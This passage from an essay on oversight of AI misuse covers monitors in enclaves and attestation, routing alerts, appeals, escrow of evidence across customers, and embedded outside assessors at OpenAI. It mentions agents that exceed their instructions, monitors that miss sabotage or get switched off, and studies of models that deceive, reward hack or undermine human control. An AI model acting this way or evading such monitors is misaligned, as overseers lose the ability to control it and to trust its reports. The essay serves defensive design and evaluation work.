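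The hardware can fail as well. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads traffic between a server's processor and its memory using less than $1,000 of equipment. They recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which would let an attacker fake step 3. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it matters mainly if the customer distrusts whoever runs the data centre. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that users of these systems must still trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and abuse monitoring, and that the guarantee is weaker than end-to-end encryption.

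Running the monitor in an enclave also doesn't protect the prompt on the servers that run the model, which need it in readable form. Protecting it there requires running the whole model in enclaves, as Apple and Google do for some of their services. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises both companies' designs for depending on proprietary hardware and closed systems, which prevents others from adopting them, and for flaws that could undermine the promised privacy.

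OpenAI is at least interested in this approach. Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining problems. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions enclaves, so customers shouldn't assume that either system uses them. OpenAI's customers can check the white paper for whether the monitor runs in an enclave, who approves new versions, and whether anyone independent can inspect it.

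If the monitor runs in the customer's own cloud account, the trust problem is partly reversed. The customer can watch the network and confirm that only alerts leave, but the provider can't be sure the customer hasn't altered the monitor or switched it off. Attestation can help here too, because the provider can check the monitor's hash and refuse to serve the model if the hash is wrong.

### Who receives the alert

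Suppose a thief steals the key that the shop's agents use to log in to their model provider, then attacks other companies with it. With EFS, automated systems analyse a rolling window of the shop's traffic and create a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses, according to Pogorelec. The shop's staff can look up the sessions in their own storage, see that nobody at the shop started them, and cancel the key. With PSP, the shop receives the full alert and can do the same, while OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, such as "cyber misuse, high severity".

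Whether that is enough depends on who is behind the misuse:

| Who is behind it | What the customer can do with the alert | What a provider can do with a category and severity |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with the customer's key | Confirm the theft and cancel the key | Suspend the key, which also interrupts the victim's work |
| An employee of the customer | Investigate the employee | Very little that the customer couldn't do better |
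| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Stop the agent and undo its work | Notice that failures are increasing, but not learn why |
| The customer | Stop, or carry on more carefully | Suspend the customer, without proof |
| A group working through several customers | See its own part of the pattern | See several alerts that nothing connects |

Sending alerts about theft and employee misconduct to the customer makes sense, because the customer knows what its staff were supposed to be doing and many regulated firms already have people with clearance to read this material. It is harder to decide who should be alerted when an agent exceeds its instructions, because only the provider can retrain the model. OpenAI could read the internal sessions that revealed failures its tests had missed, but it won't learn about a new kind of failure at a law firm unless the firm chooses to share the transcript.

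If the customer is the wrongdoer, an alert sent only to the customer warns no one else. Under Anthropic's September announcement, flags go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there". The announcement doesn't mention a copy for Anthropic.

Anthropic has other evidence about its customers, because even under zero data retention it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules. For customers with temporary zero data retention on the Fable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and enforcement apply to all traffic, and that the company may withdraw the arrangement after misuse. This helps with requests that look harmful on their own. But Anthropic built EFS for attacks whose individual requests don't look harmful, and a dishonest customer could be behind such an attack.

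An honest customer might ignore alerts too, perhaps because the person who used to read them has left. A provider could ask customers to acknowledge each alert. If nobody does so within three days, the provider would receive the alert's category and severity. It would then learn only about the alerts that customers leave unacknowledged. A dishonest customer could acknowledge every alert, so for the most severe categories the provider should probably receive the signal immediately, as OpenAI does.

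A signal doesn't prove misuse, though. The more accurate monitor in the base-rate example raised about 4.5 correct flags and 10 false ones, and all of them would carry the same label, "cyber misuse, high severity". OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing the relevant content. If each flag belongs to a different customer, and 8 of the 10 innocent customers clear themselves but no guilty one can, then 2 innocent customers and about 4.5 guilty ones would remain flagged. The share of correct flags would rise from 31% to 69%.

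Silence is much weaker evidence if innocent customers have reasons to stay silent. If only 2 of the 10 clear themselves, the share reaches just 36%. Hospitals, banks and law firms have the most reason to want escrow, but they are also the least free to send transcripts to a provider. They could instead let a lawyer or auditor with the right clearance read the flagged sessions and report whether the sessions were legitimate.

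An appeal also requires the customer to produce the real transcript. A dishonest customer could delete or edit a session stored on its own servers. The provider could detect edits by keeping a hash of each session when it happens and checking it against any transcript the customer later shares. Adding a random number that only the customer keeps to each session before hashing would stop anyone at the provider from testing guesses about short texts. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a million sessions would take 32 MB. They couldn't restore a deleted session, but they would prove that one was missing. Neither company's announcement mentions anything like this.

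### Patterns that span several customers

One group can also spread its misuse across customers, for example by using keys stolen from five companies. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether EFS compares different customers' accounts. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, Pogorelec reports, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Amazon and Google would therefore have to exchange some information to compare a customer on one cloud with a customer on the other.

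Categories and severities are too coarse to show which alerts come from the same group. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 alerts a month labeled "cyber misuse, medium severity", each from a different customer, and one group is behind five of them. Only 10 of the 499,500 possible pairs of alerts link two of the group's sessions. To find them, the provider needs a detail that the five sessions share, such as the address of the server that received the stolen data. That detail is content, and a customer may not want to reveal it over what could be a false alarm.

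*Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes that people who have been sexually harassed could give a complaint to an intermediary, who would forward it only if someone else complained about the same person. People may hesitate to be the first to complain, and if everyone hesitates, nobody learns that several of them would have named the same person. Callisto, a US non-profit, later offered a matching service of this kind to survivors of sexual assault.

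Cryptographers have designed versions in which even the intermediary can't read a complaint that has no match. Applied to alerts, the method would work roughly as follows. Software at each customer turns the suspicious server's address into two secret numbers, *a* and *k*, which come out the same for everyone who saw that address. The customer locks its evidence so that anyone with *k* can open it. It then deposits the locked evidence with an intermediary, along with its own number *x* and the result of

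*y* = *a*·*x* + *k*

This is the equation of a straight line. With only one point (*x*, *y*), the intermediary can't work out *k*, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. When a second customer reports the same address, the intermediary has two points on one line and can calculate

*k* = (*x*₂*y*₁ − *x*₁*y*₂) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

For example, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give *k* = (65 − 44)/3 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing *k* infeasible. A curve with more bends would require three or more matching reports before anything opens.

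This would suit the overseer's problem, because a false alarm at one customer would stay locked unless another customer had an alert about the same server. But there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, so an intermediary could compute *a* and *k* for every one and open everything. To prevent that, a separate organisation has to hold a secret used in the calculation and limit how many addresses anyone can try. The match also has to be exact, so reports of two attacks through different servers would never unlock each other. And a customer that would have reported an attack immediately might instead deposit its report and wait for a second one that never comes.

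### The case against key escrow

Escrow has a bad reputation in computer security. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Police with legal authority could have obtained both halves and listened. The plan failed, but governments later asked for similar access to encrypted messages and devices. Abelson and 14 other computer scientists and security experts argued against such access in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015).

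They argued in part that such access reverses good practice. Secure messaging systems use temporary keys and delete them, so that someone who steals a key today can't read last year's messages. To give investigators access, someone has to keep either the keys or the messages. This objection applies in full to AI escrow. With EFS, a month of the law firm's prompts will be stored and could be stolen, whereas none were stored under zero data retention. The firm probably already holds many of the same facts in its own files, which reduces the added harm, but a stored record of the prompts and the agent's reasoning would be new.

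Abelson and colleagues also warned that access mechanisms make systems more complex, and that complex systems have more flaws. Their warning seems to apply here too, since MiniMax's own security monitoring ended up storing links from zero-retention requests. EFS and PSP both need storage permissions, key servers, alerts and software that works across several clouds, and each customer has to configure its own part correctly.

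The warning about concentrated targets applies only in part. A government store of everyone's keys would be worth enormous effort to steal. With customer-held storage, a thief who breaks into one firm gets only that firm's content, which is an improvement on Anthropic's June rule. But the monitoring software is still a shared target. If an attacker inserted code into an update that every customer installs, the separate keys would offer little protection, since each customer would hand its key to the altered program. This is another reason to have someone other than the provider approve updates.

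Abelson and colleagues also asked which governments would get access, and under whose law. In a copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's servers. If the customer were sued, a court could certainly order it to produce them, so escrow creates a legal risk that deleting the logs would avoid.

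A messaging company can deliver a message without being able to read it, so giving investigators access creates a new ability. A model provider normally has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, so the monitor reads only what the company's systems already read. Escrow adds a lasting record of that content. This difference from messaging would disappear if providers ran their models in enclaves they couldn't see into, because the monitor might then be the only way to learn what a customer was doing. Customers can also refuse these arrangements and use another model, whereas a government mandate for access to messages would have applied to everyone.

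I would therefore treat the critics' objections as requirements for the design instead of a reason to reject it.

### Assessors who read the content on site

A company that won't release content can still let outsiders read it inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, introduced such a programme with four research organisations. OpenAI stores the content, holds the keys and decides what the assessors may open, but the assessors don't work for OpenAI. The content comes from OpenAI's own training, testing and internal use, so the main secrets at risk are the company's rather than its customers'.

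METR's part bears most directly on monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It gets versions of the model from different points in training, records of the model's attempts at its tasks, and the monitoring records for the same run. With both sets of records, METR can read sessions that raised no alarm and see what the monitors missed, which an outsider with only the alerts could not do.

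Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

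The publication rules determine how much of this others see. According to Apollo Research's account, which Mowshowitz also quotes, OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

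These rights are useful because a reader can at least learn that evidence is missing. But the reader must still rely on the assessor's word for what the evidence contained, much as investors rely on an accountant who has seen a company's books.

Critics think the access is too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no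 standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

How much the restriction matters depends on what an assessor is trying to find out. METR needs transcripts and monitoring records to determine whether a monitor missed sabotage, and it has them for one run. An assessor would need to see the staff's messages to each other to determine whether staff act on alerts. For example, an agent's transcript would not show why the on-call team let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert.

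On-site reading could also help with customers' content, for which neither EFS nor PSP provides an independent reader. A provider's contract could require each customer with escrowed content to let a cleared auditor read a few randomly chosen sessions a year, plus any flagged session that the customer won't explain. The auditor would work on the customer's premises and report only how many sessions broke the rules. This would give the provider some evidence about dishonest customers without sending it anyone's files.

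The auditor would need to be independent of both the customer and the provider. Customers who choose and pay their own auditors can pick lenient ones, and an auditor who depends on the provider for work has a reason to find fault with customers or to overlook faults in the provider's monitor. Paying auditors from a fund that all customers contribute to, and assigning them at random, would weaken both incentives. A law firm might still refuse an audit if its duties to clients forbid any outside reader, and the provider would then have to decide whether to offer that firm its most capable models.
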